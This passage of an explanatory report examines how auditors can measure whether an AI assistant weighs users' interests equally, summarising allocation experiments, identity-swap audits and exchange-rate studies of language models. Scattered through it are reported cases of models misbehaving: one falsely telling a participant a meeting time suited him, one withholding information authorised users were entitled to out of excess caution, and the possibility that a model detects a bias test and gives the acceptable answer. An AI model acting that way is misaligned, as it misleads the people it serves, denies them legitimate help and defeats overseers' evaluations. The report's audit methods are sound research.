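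To support a claim of equality, the auditor has to show that the weights are close, not just fail to find a difference. The auditor first chooses a margin before seeing the data, for example by treating weights as equal in practice if neither is more than 1.1 times the other. With that margin and noise of 0.5, the assistant's rate of choosing A in even contests must be between 45.25% and 54.75%. In an *equivalence test*, the auditor concludes that the weights are equal within the margin only if the whole 90% confidence interval for that rate falls inside this range. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. If the weights really are equal, an 80% chance of passing requires about 950 independent choices. If the assistant chose A in 480 of 950 contests, the interval would be roughly 48% to 53%, and the assistant would pass.

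Asking a language model the same question 950 times does not provide 950 independent choices. With randomness turned off, the model may give the same answer every time. Repeated runs of a scenario also share its quirks, such as a detail that makes B's job sound urgent. If the auditor runs each scenario 10 times and the answers within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of choices rises by a factor of 2.8, from 870 to more than 2,400. New scenarios therefore usually add more information than repetitions.

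The margin is partly an ethical choice. Even a small difference in weights can have large effects: an assistant with weights of 1.01:1 in A's favor and no choice noise would be well inside the margin, but would give A the computer every time the two users had equal claims to it. So the auditor should also set a margin for how often each user may get the computer.

### What unlimited data would leave open

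Larger samples can't remove every ambiguity. This is clearest in the theory of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goal from its actions over a series of steps. The theory describes the goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step based on the situation, the action and what happens next. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would remain possible even with unlimited data from one environment.

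If the system always acts optimally, its behaviour reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Some forms of noise reveal more. When a system makes mistakes less often the more they cost, as in the choice model above, the frequency of its mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one option to another. The investigator must know the form of the noise for this to work, and three ambiguities remain even then:

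- **Reward that moves between outcomes.** Suppose giving B an hour has a 50% chance of finishing B's job. One assistant gets a reward of 10 if the job finishes and nothing if it fails. Another gets 5 in either case. The expected reward is 5 for both, so they behave identically, although only the first has any stake in whether B benefits.
- **Reward that the system later gives back.** An assistant might gain 3 points when B's queue empties and lose them when a new job arrives. With a suitable adjustment for any discounting of future rewards, these points never change which action is best. A large reward attached to B's queue is therefore not evidence of concern for B.
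- **Situations that never arise.** If a third user, C, never asks for the computer, nothing in the data limits the weight the assistant would give C.

Data from other environments can resolve the first of these ambiguities. If the chance of finishing B's job fell to 10%, the first assistant would expect a reward of 1 from giving B the hour, while the second would still expect 5. They would then make different choices whenever the hour was worth between 1 and 5 to A. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments for this reason, and Skalse and Abate credit earlier researchers with showing that this reduces the ambiguity (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). New environments can also show how the assistant treats C. They don't resolve the ambiguity from reward that the system later gives back, but that ambiguity doesn't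 affect what it will do.

The example also shows the risk of extrapolating from one environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that data from one environment may place no limit on the expected reward in another wherever the probabilities of the possible outcomes differ between the two. This result applies when rewards can depend on what happens after an action, as they must if the assistant cares whether B's job finishes.

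All of this assumes that the investigator has the right model of how goals lead to actions. Skalse and Abate point out that such models are never completely accurate for people. Learning the model and the goal together from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem because, as they note, others have proved that it always allows degenerate solutions. An auditor of an AI system has an advantage because they can test parts of the model separately, for example by checking whether choice noise falls as the stakes rise.

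### How economists recover weights inside a household

Economists face a similar problem when they study couples, because surveys usually record what a household buys but not who benefits. The standard approach, which Pierre-André Chiappori developed, assumes that a couple wastes nothing and so acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the two partners' interests. The weights may change with each partner's bargaining power.

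To learn about the weights, economists look for two kinds of data. One is spending that is clearly for one person, such as spending on women's or men's clothing. The other is a change that could affect bargaining power without affecting the couple's tastes or total budget. For instance, if a government starts paying child benefit to mothers instead of fathers, the couple's income stays the same, so a shift in spending from his clothes to hers would suggest that her weight has risen.

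An auditor could do the same with an assistant by keeping both jobs fixed and changing which user pays for the subscription. Suppose the division of time moves from 6–6 to 8–4 when A pays instead of B. If each user's benefit is a benefit factor times the logarithm of their hours, as in the earlier 8–4 example, and the assistant sums weighted benefits, then the ratio of A's weight to B's has doubled. The auditor doesn't need to know the benefit factors, because they stay the same and cancel out.

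But without the benefit factors, the auditor can't tell where the weights started. If the factors are equal, the weights went from 1:1 to 2:1, so the assistant began to favour A. If A's factor is twice B's, they went from 1:2 to 1:1, so it stopped favouring B. Household economists have the same problem. Under the basic assumptions, they can often tell how each partner's share of the household's resources responds to a change, but not how large the share was to begin with. Some therefore assume that people's tastes stay much the same when they marry, and use single people's spending in place of the missing information. An auditor who can measure what A and B gain from an hour doesn't need such a substitute.

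## What have language models done when dividing goods among several people?

Since 2025, several research groups have asked language models to divide goods, work or attention among people. Most measured how fair or efficient the results were, and none estimated how much weight a model gave each person. The experiments still provide evidence about the models' aggregation rules, and some show why a person might lose out even if the weights were equal.

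### Models compared with people

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models the same ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in a 2007 questionnaire. Each problem described a few people, three to six goods that couldn't be split, and how much each person valued each good. Three problems also included money. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, and each answered every problem 100 times. In most problems, the model's task was to find the fairest allocation as a planner with no share of its own.

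The paper gives an example of how much ideas of fairness can differ. Person A values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person B values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Aim | Goods to A | Goods to B | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 and 3 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Highest minimum | 1 | 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| No envy | 1 | 2 | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Equal benefits | 3 | 1 | 35 | 35 | 70 |

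An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's goods. The last two rows each leave a good unused.

People often chose equal benefits, but the models rarely did. In one problem, only one allocation made everyone's benefit exactly equal. It was the most common answer among people, proposed by 32.6% of them, but GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. In another problem, three people could each have one good, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and the planner also had 5 units of money. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and the total benefit is then 5 units below the maximum of 140. Of the people asked, 55.1% chose this allocation, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's, and none of Claude's or Llama's.

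The models more often chose allocations that were efficient or envy-free. Their explanations suggest that they handed out the goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. This procedure often maximises the total benefit but seldom equalises benefits between people, so using it doesn't show that a model was unconcerned about inequality.

In a second experiment, Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a short list of allocations. GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. These results support the explanation that both models had trouble finding equal allocations on their own. Gemini and Llama still chose the equal allocation less than 2% of the time.

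These results are weak evidence about weights. If a model sums weighted benefits and chooses the first row of the table, A's weight could be anything from 0.78 to 2 times B's. The second row is better evidence about the rule, because no weights would lead a summing model to choose it. To give good 3 to B, the model would need to weight B at least 1.4 times as heavily as A, and it would then give B good 1 as well. B's larger benefit in that row therefore suggests inequality aversion or some other rule, not a preference for B.

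The models' answers also changed when the researchers reordered the goods or the people, so what each person received may have depended partly on their place in the list.

### When models are told to be fair

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) used tens of thousands of randomly generated problems instead of ten designed by hand. A typical problem had 5 people and 15 objects. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the objects "fairly" and to answer without any reasoning. They did not define "fairly".

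They compared each allocation's total benefit with the highest possible total. They also measured envy, after allowing each person to ignore one object in anyone else's bundle. On this measure, 100% means that no envy remains, while 35% means that someone values their own objects only 35% as much as another person's remaining objects. The average scores were:

| Allocator | Score on envy | Share of the highest total |
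|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Algorithm that maximises the product of benefits | 100% | 86% |

Maximising the product of benefits is the same as maximising the equally weighted sum of their logarithms. The algorithm gave up some total benefit to avoid envy, whereas the models kept the total high but left a lot of envy.

The gap widened as people's values became more unequal. The algorithm's total fell sharply, while the models' totals stayed high and their scores on envy dropped. In the most varied problems, one person's values for the 15 objects could add up to 150 and another's to 1,350.

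This is roughly what a model would do if it gave equal weight to every point of stated value and added the points up. But the prompt gave no reason to think a point meant the same thing for everyone. If an auditor rescaled each person's values to the same total, the summing rule would appear to give the second person nine times the weight of the first. The experiment suggests low inequality aversion on the stated scale but can't show whether that scale treats people equally.

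Different scales are not the whole explanation. Cookson and colleagues also tested the models on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit.org, a website where people divide goods. In these problems, each person's values add up to 1,000. The models produced less envy on them than on random problems, even when everyone's values in the random problems also had the same total.

All three models scored higher on envy when the prompt defined the criterion and asked them to meet it, although their scores still fell as people's values diverged. The researchers then presented the same task as a mathematical puzzle, with no mention of fairness or goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed steady, so at least part of their earlier preference for the total came from how they interpreted the task. Claude still favoured the total.

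Skill also affected the results. Claude and Gemini achieved higher totals when the prompt listed everyone's values for each object together, perhaps because this made it easier to see who valued it most. A model that falls short of the highest possible total may be giving up some of it for fairness, or it may have made a mistake.

When there were as many objects as people, the models were more likely to give everyone the same number, even when this lowered the total. They seem to split equally out of habit, but come closer to maximizing the total when there are more objects to distribute. Describing the people as siblings dividing heirlooms, or as teams dividing machines, made little difference.

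### Handing out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a long series of allocations instead of one. Each model assigned questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models identified by anonymous codes such as AAA. There were 63 sequences of 50 questions. A question answered wrongly went back to the allocator, so a sequence could last about 100 rounds.

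The benchmark treats each assignment as an opportunity to work, so it measures a recipient's welfare by the number of questions received. Evenness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 1 when every recipient gets the same number. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to the cost of producing them.

| Allocator | Evenness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
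| Kimi-K2, the most even model | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5-High, the least even model | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Always choose whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| Choose from those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 |

All 20 models distributed the work less evenly but somewhat more efficiently than random choice would have. None came close to the efficiency of the simple rule in the last row.

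Shi and colleagues call this a utilitarian orientation, but the label doesn't quite fit. Each question adds one unit to its recipient's welfare, whoever that is, so a model that only summed welfare with equal weights would have no reason to prefer one recipient to another. Choosing the more capable recipients shows that the model valued correct answers, which the benchmark does not count as a benefit to anyone. The experiment therefore measures a trade-off between evenness and output, and a model could send AAA most of the work without giving AAA's interests any extra weight.

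The allocator's beliefs about ability also complicate the result. The allocator saw a rating of each recipient at the start. Several models that rank highly as general chatbots relied more on these ratings than on the recipients' actual results, so a recipient with a poor rating could lose work that it would have done well. The allocators also saw only the last three rounds at each step, which may have increased the ratings' influence.

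The balance between evenness and output was easy to shift. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation reduced its evenness from 0.59 to 0.45. Across ten models, promising rewards for equal distributions and threatening penalties for unequal ones each raised evenness by an average of 0.08, while appeals to social norms or shared values raised it by 0.03 or less. Any estimate of a model's inequality aversion from this task would therefore apply only to the instructions used.

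### An assistant with several users

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to the case of an assistant with several principals. It tests 26 models and describes the assistant's problem as maximising a weighted sum of the users' benefits. But the benchmark sets the weights itself and checks whether the model follows them.

In one task, between 2 and 10 users send requests to a shared assistant. Each user has an authority level from 1 to 10. The prompt tells the model to satisfy every request if it can, and to follow the user with more authority if two requests conflict. The requests contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Most models satisfied fewer of these requirements when the users' requests conflicted:

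| Model | Requirements met, compatible requests | Requirements met, conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

Yang and colleagues tested whether these falls occurred because users with less authority drew effort away from those with more. They tested four models with only a single user, who had top authority. Qwen3-30B then met 11 percentage points more of that user's requirements and GPT-4o-mini nearly 6 points more, so competition between users explains some of those two models' errors. It does not explain the errors of GPT-5.2, which hardly changed, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did 7 points worse.

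The researchers also tested whether a user's job title influenced the models beyond the stated authority level. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, often an intern, and told the model that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 63.6% of the requirements, down from 70.3% when titles and authority matched, so it was partly following job titles despite clear instructions not to. The other three models changed by less than 1 point.

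It is not known whether assertive wording gets a user more effort from a model than rank does. The paper suggests that models may favour assertive users when they lack a clear rule for resolving conflicts, but it doesn't test this. The closest evidence comes from a task in which the assistant guards confidential information and some unauthorised users urgently press for access. This pressure made little difference to how well the models protected the information, but those users were not competing with anyone for the assistant's time.

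That task did show that one user's presence can leave another worse off. When unauthorised users were part of the conversation, GPT-5.2 gave authorised users the information they were entitled to only 60% of the time, compared with 99.5% when the authorised users were alone. The model apparently became too cautious, and nothing suggests that it cared less about the authorised users.

A third task, scheduling a meeting, gives the participants equal weight. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. In one failure, a participant called Rupert said he could attend on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00, but Llama 3 70B announced a meeting for everyone at 10:30 and told Rupert that the time suited him.

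The model may have lost track of what Rupert had said, though someone who saw only the schedule might conclude that it gave his interests little weight. In four models, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organiser spoke for all the participants, although their constraints were the same. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of several people.

### How the question affects the criterion

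*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined which ideas of fairness language models apply. The models judged their own shares and did not allocate goods among other people. Each was told it was one of four pirates dividing ten items, and asked whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. Seven models answered the same questions as 150 people, giving about 1,500 responses each.

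The researchers then used another language model to identify the criterion in the written reasoning of three of the models. When a model saw only its own items and had to say whether they were acceptable, it usually checked whether it had at least a quarter of the total value. When it saw everyone's items and could swap, its reasoning was mostly about its own gain. When it had to judge acceptability and was also told how the others valued their items, it usually checked whether it envied anyone. But when an allocation was already envy-free, the models tended to cite the absence of envy whatever the question.

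A second language model largely agreed with these classifications, but a model's written reasoning may not have determined its answer. The study also can't show that the same shifts occur when a model divides things among others. But Hosseini and Khanna found a similar shift in models acting as planners. GPT-4o and Claude followed different criteria when writing an allocation than when picking one from a list. An auditor might therefore estimate different aggregation rules for the same model depending on the kind of question used.

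### Who gets the larger share

The usual measures of fairness ignore people's names, so they are poorly suited to detecting favouritism. Suppose an assistant divides three objects between A and B every night. Both people value the first two objects at 10 each. A coin flip decides which of them values the third at 12 and which values it at 10. One assistant always gives A two objects and B one. Another alternates who gets two, ignoring the values.

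On average, both assistants achieve about 97% of the highest possible total. Both always pass the envy test that Cookson and colleagues used, and the average nightly gap between the two people's benefits is the same for both. But over 100 nights, the first assistant gives A the third object 100 times, while the second gives it to A 50 times. The first assistant is not swap invariant, because it gives A the third object even when B values it more.

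Role swaps would expose such a difference, and varying the cost of helping each person would help measure it, but none of the allocation studies does both. Cookson and colleagues vary the benefits widely but not the costs or the people's identities. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, recipients differ in ability and cost, but the benchmark never swaps these between them. Yang and colleagues swap job titles, but they tell the model which weights to use. Other researchers have estimated exchange rates between groups by changing who the recipients are.

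The random problems already contain some of the missing evidence. The people in them are called Person 1, Person 2 and so on, and their values are all generated the same way. With the models' individual answers, an investigator could check whether Person 1 receives objects that Person 5 values more, and how large the difference has to be before Person 5 gets them. A preference for Person 1 would count against swap invariance, though it might reflect only a tendency to start at the top of the list.

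## What happens when only the recipient's identity is changed?

In an identity swap, an auditor keeps the needs, costs and benefits in a case the same and changes only which person they belong to. Swapping two users' names has the same effect as swapping everything else about them, so it is a simple way to carry out the role swaps described earlier.

Suppose users A and B each have a job waiting, one X and the other Y, and only one of them can have the computer tonight. The auditor writes four prompts, covering both ways to assign the jobs to the users and presenting each in both orders. The table shows whom each of three assistants would choose.

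| Prompt | Always chooses job X | Always serves the first user | Always favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with X, then B with Y | A | A | A |
| B with Y, then A with X | A | B | A |
| B with X, then A with Y | B | B | A |
| A with Y, then B with X | B | A | A |

All three assistants choose A in the first prompt. Over the full set, the first two each choose A twice and the third chooses A every time. A real system may mix these tendencies, so the auditor runs many such sets and compares how often each user gets the computer.

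### An early audit of a language model

Social scientists have long used swaps like this to audit human decision-makers. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues did the same with Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, a visa or an organ transplant. In each one, "yes" was the better answer for that person. They then filled blanks in the questions with every combination of 9 ages, 5 races and 3 genders, which produced 9,450 prompts.

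The researchers converted the probability that Claude would answer "yes" to log odds and compared each group with a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 means that a group has a 73% chance of a "yes" where he would have 50%. Women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups scored above zero, while people over 60 scored below it. When the prompt gave a name instead of stating race and gender, the positive scores were much smaller, and the score for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Most of the differences disappeared when the prompt warned that discrimination was illegal or asked the model to think first about how to avoid it.

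These scores show that identity affected the answers, but they can't be read as weights. Claude judged one person at a time, so a "yes" for one person took nothing from anyone else. Suppose it answers "yes" when a person's weighted benefit seems large enough, with the choice noise described earlier. A score of 1 would then mean the group has 1.65 times the baseline weight if the noise is 0.5, but only 1.11 times if the noise is 0.1. Age also affects benefit directly in some of the questions. An 80-year-old may gain fewer years from a transplant than a 60-year-old, so a lower chance of a "yes" could be consistent with equal weights.

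### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. For example, one outcome might be that a certain number of people from one country survive a terminal illness, and the other that a different number from another country do. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

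They then estimated a utility for every outcome. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility, $\mu$, and some random variation, $\sigma$. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as the gap between them grows relative to the noise.

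For each group X, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people, N:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person from the group. The slope, $a_X$, determines how much the utility rises as the number grows. To get an exchange rate, the researchers looked for the numbers of people in two groups that have equal utility.

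By this method, GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It would trade about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues describe these as "morally concerning biases" and note that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

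### How a small gap becomes a large ratio

When two groups' curves have the same slope, $a$, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = \exp\left(\frac{b_Y - b_X}{a}\right)$$

If a model counted each Japanese life as $w$ American lives, the gap between the two curves would be $a \ln w$, and the formula would correctly give $w$. But the formula divides the gap by the slope $a$ and then exponentiates the result, so a small gap can produce a very large ratio when the slope is shallow.

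In an invented example, saving one person in Japan has 0.46 more utility than saving one in the United States. The fitted utilities in *Utility Engineering* run from about −3 to 3, so this is a fairly small gap. The combined noise, the denominator in the probability formula, is 1.

| Slope | Chooses 1 person in Japan over 1 in the US | Chooses 10 people over 1 from the same country | US lives per Japanese life |
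|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 68% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 59% | 99 |

The preference for Japan in one-against-one comparisons is the same in every row, and only the model's response to the number of people changes. In the second row, it would save 10 Americans over 1 American only 68% of the time, which is oddly low for people of any nationality. So an exchange rate of 10 to 1 may come from a strong preference for one group or from weak attention to numbers, and a reader can't tell which without knowing the slope.

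Estimation errors grow in the same way. With a slope of 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the gap multiplies or divides the exchange rate by 1.65. Mazeika and colleagues left out groups whose utilities didn't fit a logarithmic curve well, and the curves they show for GPT-4o fit closely. But a close fit on the utility scale can still leave a wide range of possible exchange rates.

If the slopes differ, there is no single exchange rate. Suppose the slope is 0.25 for country X and 0.2 for country Y, and saving one person in Y has 0.3 more utility than saving one in X. Then saving 1 life in Y has the same utility as saving 3.3 in X, but saving 1,000 lives in Y has the same utility as saving only 834 in X, so the country whose lives are valued more changes as the numbers grow.

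### Lives saved or good news?

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun the released code argued that the models might have been reading the options as two pieces of news and picking the more welcome one, rather than deciding whom to save. In the critic's example, news that somebody in Nigeria has survived malaria is simply good. The same news about somebody in the United States also implies that an American caught a disease that is very rare there, perhaps because of an outbreak. A model could prefer the first piece of news without valuing the Nigerian's life more.

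The critic then reworded the options so that each one also said that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to 1:

| Comparison | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

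The groups stayed in the same order, but the critic wasn't sure that the method, given its noise, could distinguish a rate of 1.4 from 1.

The paper's first author replied that the team had meant the models to compare states of the world. An option that mentions the other group's deaths describes a different state, so its utility could reasonably differ. The author also said that people die of terminal illnesses everywhere, but of malaria only in some places. Adding that the people "would otherwise die" had hardly changed the size of the rates. The author agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether choosing one option ruled out the other.

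Mazeika and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation or relabelled the options. This is good evidence that the answers weren't random. But the correlation over many outcomes can be high even when the gap between two countries changes a lot, and the exchange rates depend on that gap.

The rewording may have corrected a misreading, or it may have drawn the model's attention to how many people would die. In the invented example, raising the slope from 0.2 to 1 reduces the exchange rate from 10 to 1.6 without changing the preference between countries. An auditor could check this by reporting the slopes and gaps for both wordings. Even so, a rate that falls from 6.2 to 1.7 when the question becomes clearer shouldn't be reported as a fixed property of the model. Another commenter doubted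 that the original answers would predict how GPT-4o would advise a charity or run a company.

### Allowing the model to choose neither

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the ranking of countries arose because the model had to choose between two options and couldn't say they were equally good. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the 11 countries in the earlier analysis, three times in each direction. On a 4-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a 5-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

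An appendix to *Utility Engineering* reports that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging the answers over both orders turns these habits into a 50–50 result. The utility models fitted the averaged answers much better, which supports the paper's interpretation that the habits expressed indifference.

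So their method can detect a tie if the model breaks it by letter or at random. If the model breaks ties by country, the averaging doesn't remove the habit, which then looks like a preference. But a tie-breaker should have no effect once one option saves more people, so on its own it couldn't produce a rate of 10 to 1 unless the numbers in the questions were far apart.

The neutral answers are also ambiguous. GPT-4o may have given the lives equal weight, or it may have learned to avoid taking sides whenever a question compares nationalities. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by offering the neutral option with unequal numbers. A model that gives every life equal weight should have no preference between 10 people in Nigeria and 10 in the United States, but it should have one between 10 people in one country and 1,000 in the other. A model that still chose "No preference" would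 be refusing to compare the groups.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. Their 4-point result confirms that GPT-4o ranks countries when it has to, but does not show that it would trade 10 lives for 1. Their 5-point result makes it hard to claim that the ranking reflects a settled view about whose lives matter more.

### Answers after reasoning

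*Utility Engineering*'s first author also conceded in the online discussion that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when the models reasoned before answering. The author compared answers given without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people, and said the team would add the results to the paper, but gave no figures in the discussion.

Reasoning may have let a model detect that nationality was irrelevant. It may also have let the model detect a test for bias and work out the acceptable answer. Either effect would bring the rate closer to 1, but only the first would be likely to help someone whose nationality was mentioned in an ordinary scheduling task.

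Reasoning can change models' judgements on other subjects too. Khan and colleagues had five models compare cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values, such as a long-term or short-term outlook. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. An auditor should therefore test an assistant with the same amount of reasoning as it uses when it allocates time between A and B. If it answers some requests immediately and reasons before answering others, the auditor should test it both with and without reasoning.

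### Newer models and different labels

In October 2025, an independent writer used a similar method to estimate exchange rates for newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast. Many of the differences were as large as GPT-4o's or larger:

| Model | Groups | Lives in the first group per life in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White and Black people | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White and South Asian people | 18 |
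| GPT-5 | White people and other racial groups | About 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Men and women | 4.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Men and women | About 1.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Racial groups, and men and women | About 1 |

GPT-5 treated the other racial groups almost equally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern. The re-run suggests that GPT-4o wasn't the only model to give unequal answers to this kind of question. But the objections to the original wording and to the logarithm also apply here, so the sizes of the ratios are much less certain than their direction.

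Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most extreme ratio. It apparently valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as highly as officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. With a slope of 0.1 and the same noise as in the invented example, a model that chose the immigrant over the officer in 81% of one-against-one comparisons would produce that ratio.

Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of the groups in that comparison and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although the two phrases usually describe the same people. In a smaller test, the critic of the original paper had similarly found that GPT-4o-mini preferred giving years of healthy life to "you" over "you" described as an AI assistant, and ranked an AI assistant that the prompt didn't call "you" lower still.

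If the models were weighing people rather than descriptions, describing the same person differently shouldn't change that person's weight. These results suggest that the models were responding at least partly to the tone of a phrase, or to what it implies about the speaker. An auditor can check for this by including several labels for each group. If labels for the same group differ as much as the groups do, the exchange rate is weak evidence of whose interests the model favours.

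### Country and pronouns in a team

*Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) studied how models allocate places on a software team, which is closer to most decisions an assistant makes than saving lives from an illness. The researchers arranged 1,000 real profiles from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, into 100 groups of ten, with two people from each of five countries in every group. Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4o-mini each had to pick six people from every group and give each of them one task from a list of 56. Each model handled every group ten times, for 3,000 decisions in all.

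Candidates from Nigeria and those who used she/her pronouns were less likely to get a place, while candidates from Brazil and the United Kingdom and those who used he/they pronouns were more likely to get one. The models also gave women more communicative and supportive tasks and men more technical ones. Counting places alone would miss this difference in tasks, because two people can each get one task and still receive very different opportunities.

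Every profile belonged to a different person, so this wasn't an identity swap. Parziale and colleagues used regression to adjust for the length and tone of each biography, years of experience, education and other features. But the models read the whole biography, which may have contained relevant details that the adjustment missed. Parziale and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to a swap, in which Nakano and colleagues changed only a candidate's location and found that this could change whom ChatGPT recruited.

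Even if the swap changed only the candidate's identity, this task wouldn't measure how much weight the model gives to a candidate's interests. The model is prompted to act as a recruiter, so it chooses people for what they would contribute to the team, and the prompt doesn't include how much a place would benefit them. The lower selection rate for Nigerian candidates could therefore be statistical discrimination, based on a wrong guess about their skill.

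### What an identity implies

A consistent difference after a proper swap is evidence that a system doesn't treat the tested identities equally under that wording. The written facts can't explain the difference because they are the same for both people, but the system's inferences from each identity could still explain it.

GPT-4o, for example, ranked countries roughly from poorer to richer: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. It might have put poorer countries first because it assumed their people were worse off and gave priority to the worse off. That rule can be swap invariant. But this is only one possible explanation for the country ranking, and it is less convincing for religion, where the model put atheists ahead of Christians.

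To test it, the auditor could say that both people have the same income, age, health and number of years to gain. The auditor could then make the American poor and the Nigerian rich. A model that prioritises poorer people should now favour the American, while one that favours Nigerians regardless of income should not.

The test must change slightly when the recipients are the assistant's own users. A name may suggest a person's sex or background, but the assistant may also have information that user A pays for the subscription or complains more often. An auditor who swaps only the names leaves these differences in place. If the assistant still favours A's account after the swap, the reason may be the account and not the person, so the auditor should swap each feature separately.

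### When a swap finds no difference

A swap may show no difference because the developer trained the model to answer such questions evenly. The write-up of the October 2025 re-run gives this as the suspected reason for Grok 4 Fast's nearly equal exchange rates across race and sex, although the rates alone can't confirm it. If so, the model might still treat people differently in a task that doesn't look like a test of prejudice.

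Averages can also hide differences that go in opposite directions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models used in hiring, found little or no bias between groups on average when the models had a clear job description to compare candidates with, but it warns that a lack of significant findings doesn't mean the models are neutral. One model, Nemotron, gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 when the name suggested a Hispanic man and 85 when it suggested a South Asian woman. If an employer interviewed only candidates who scored at least 80, the surgeon would get an interview only under the South Asian name, even if differences in other jobs brought the average gap to zero.

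## Can evidence from inside the model show how it weighs people?

Allocations, identity swaps and separate forecasts may all fail to show whether an assistant favors A because it counts A's benefit for more or because it expects A to gain more. An investigator with access to the model's activations could look for its estimates of each user's gain, change them and see whether the allocation changes. Outsiders can do this only with models whose parameters the developer has published.

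A *probe* is a simple formula that an investigator trains to predict something, such as B's expected gain, from a model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to recognisable ideas. In *activation patching*, the investigator runs the model on two prompts and copies selected activations from one run into the other. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that the investigator adds to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Investigators often make one by taking the average activations from examples with the behaviour and subtracting the average from examples without it.

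### Features that change how much a model gives

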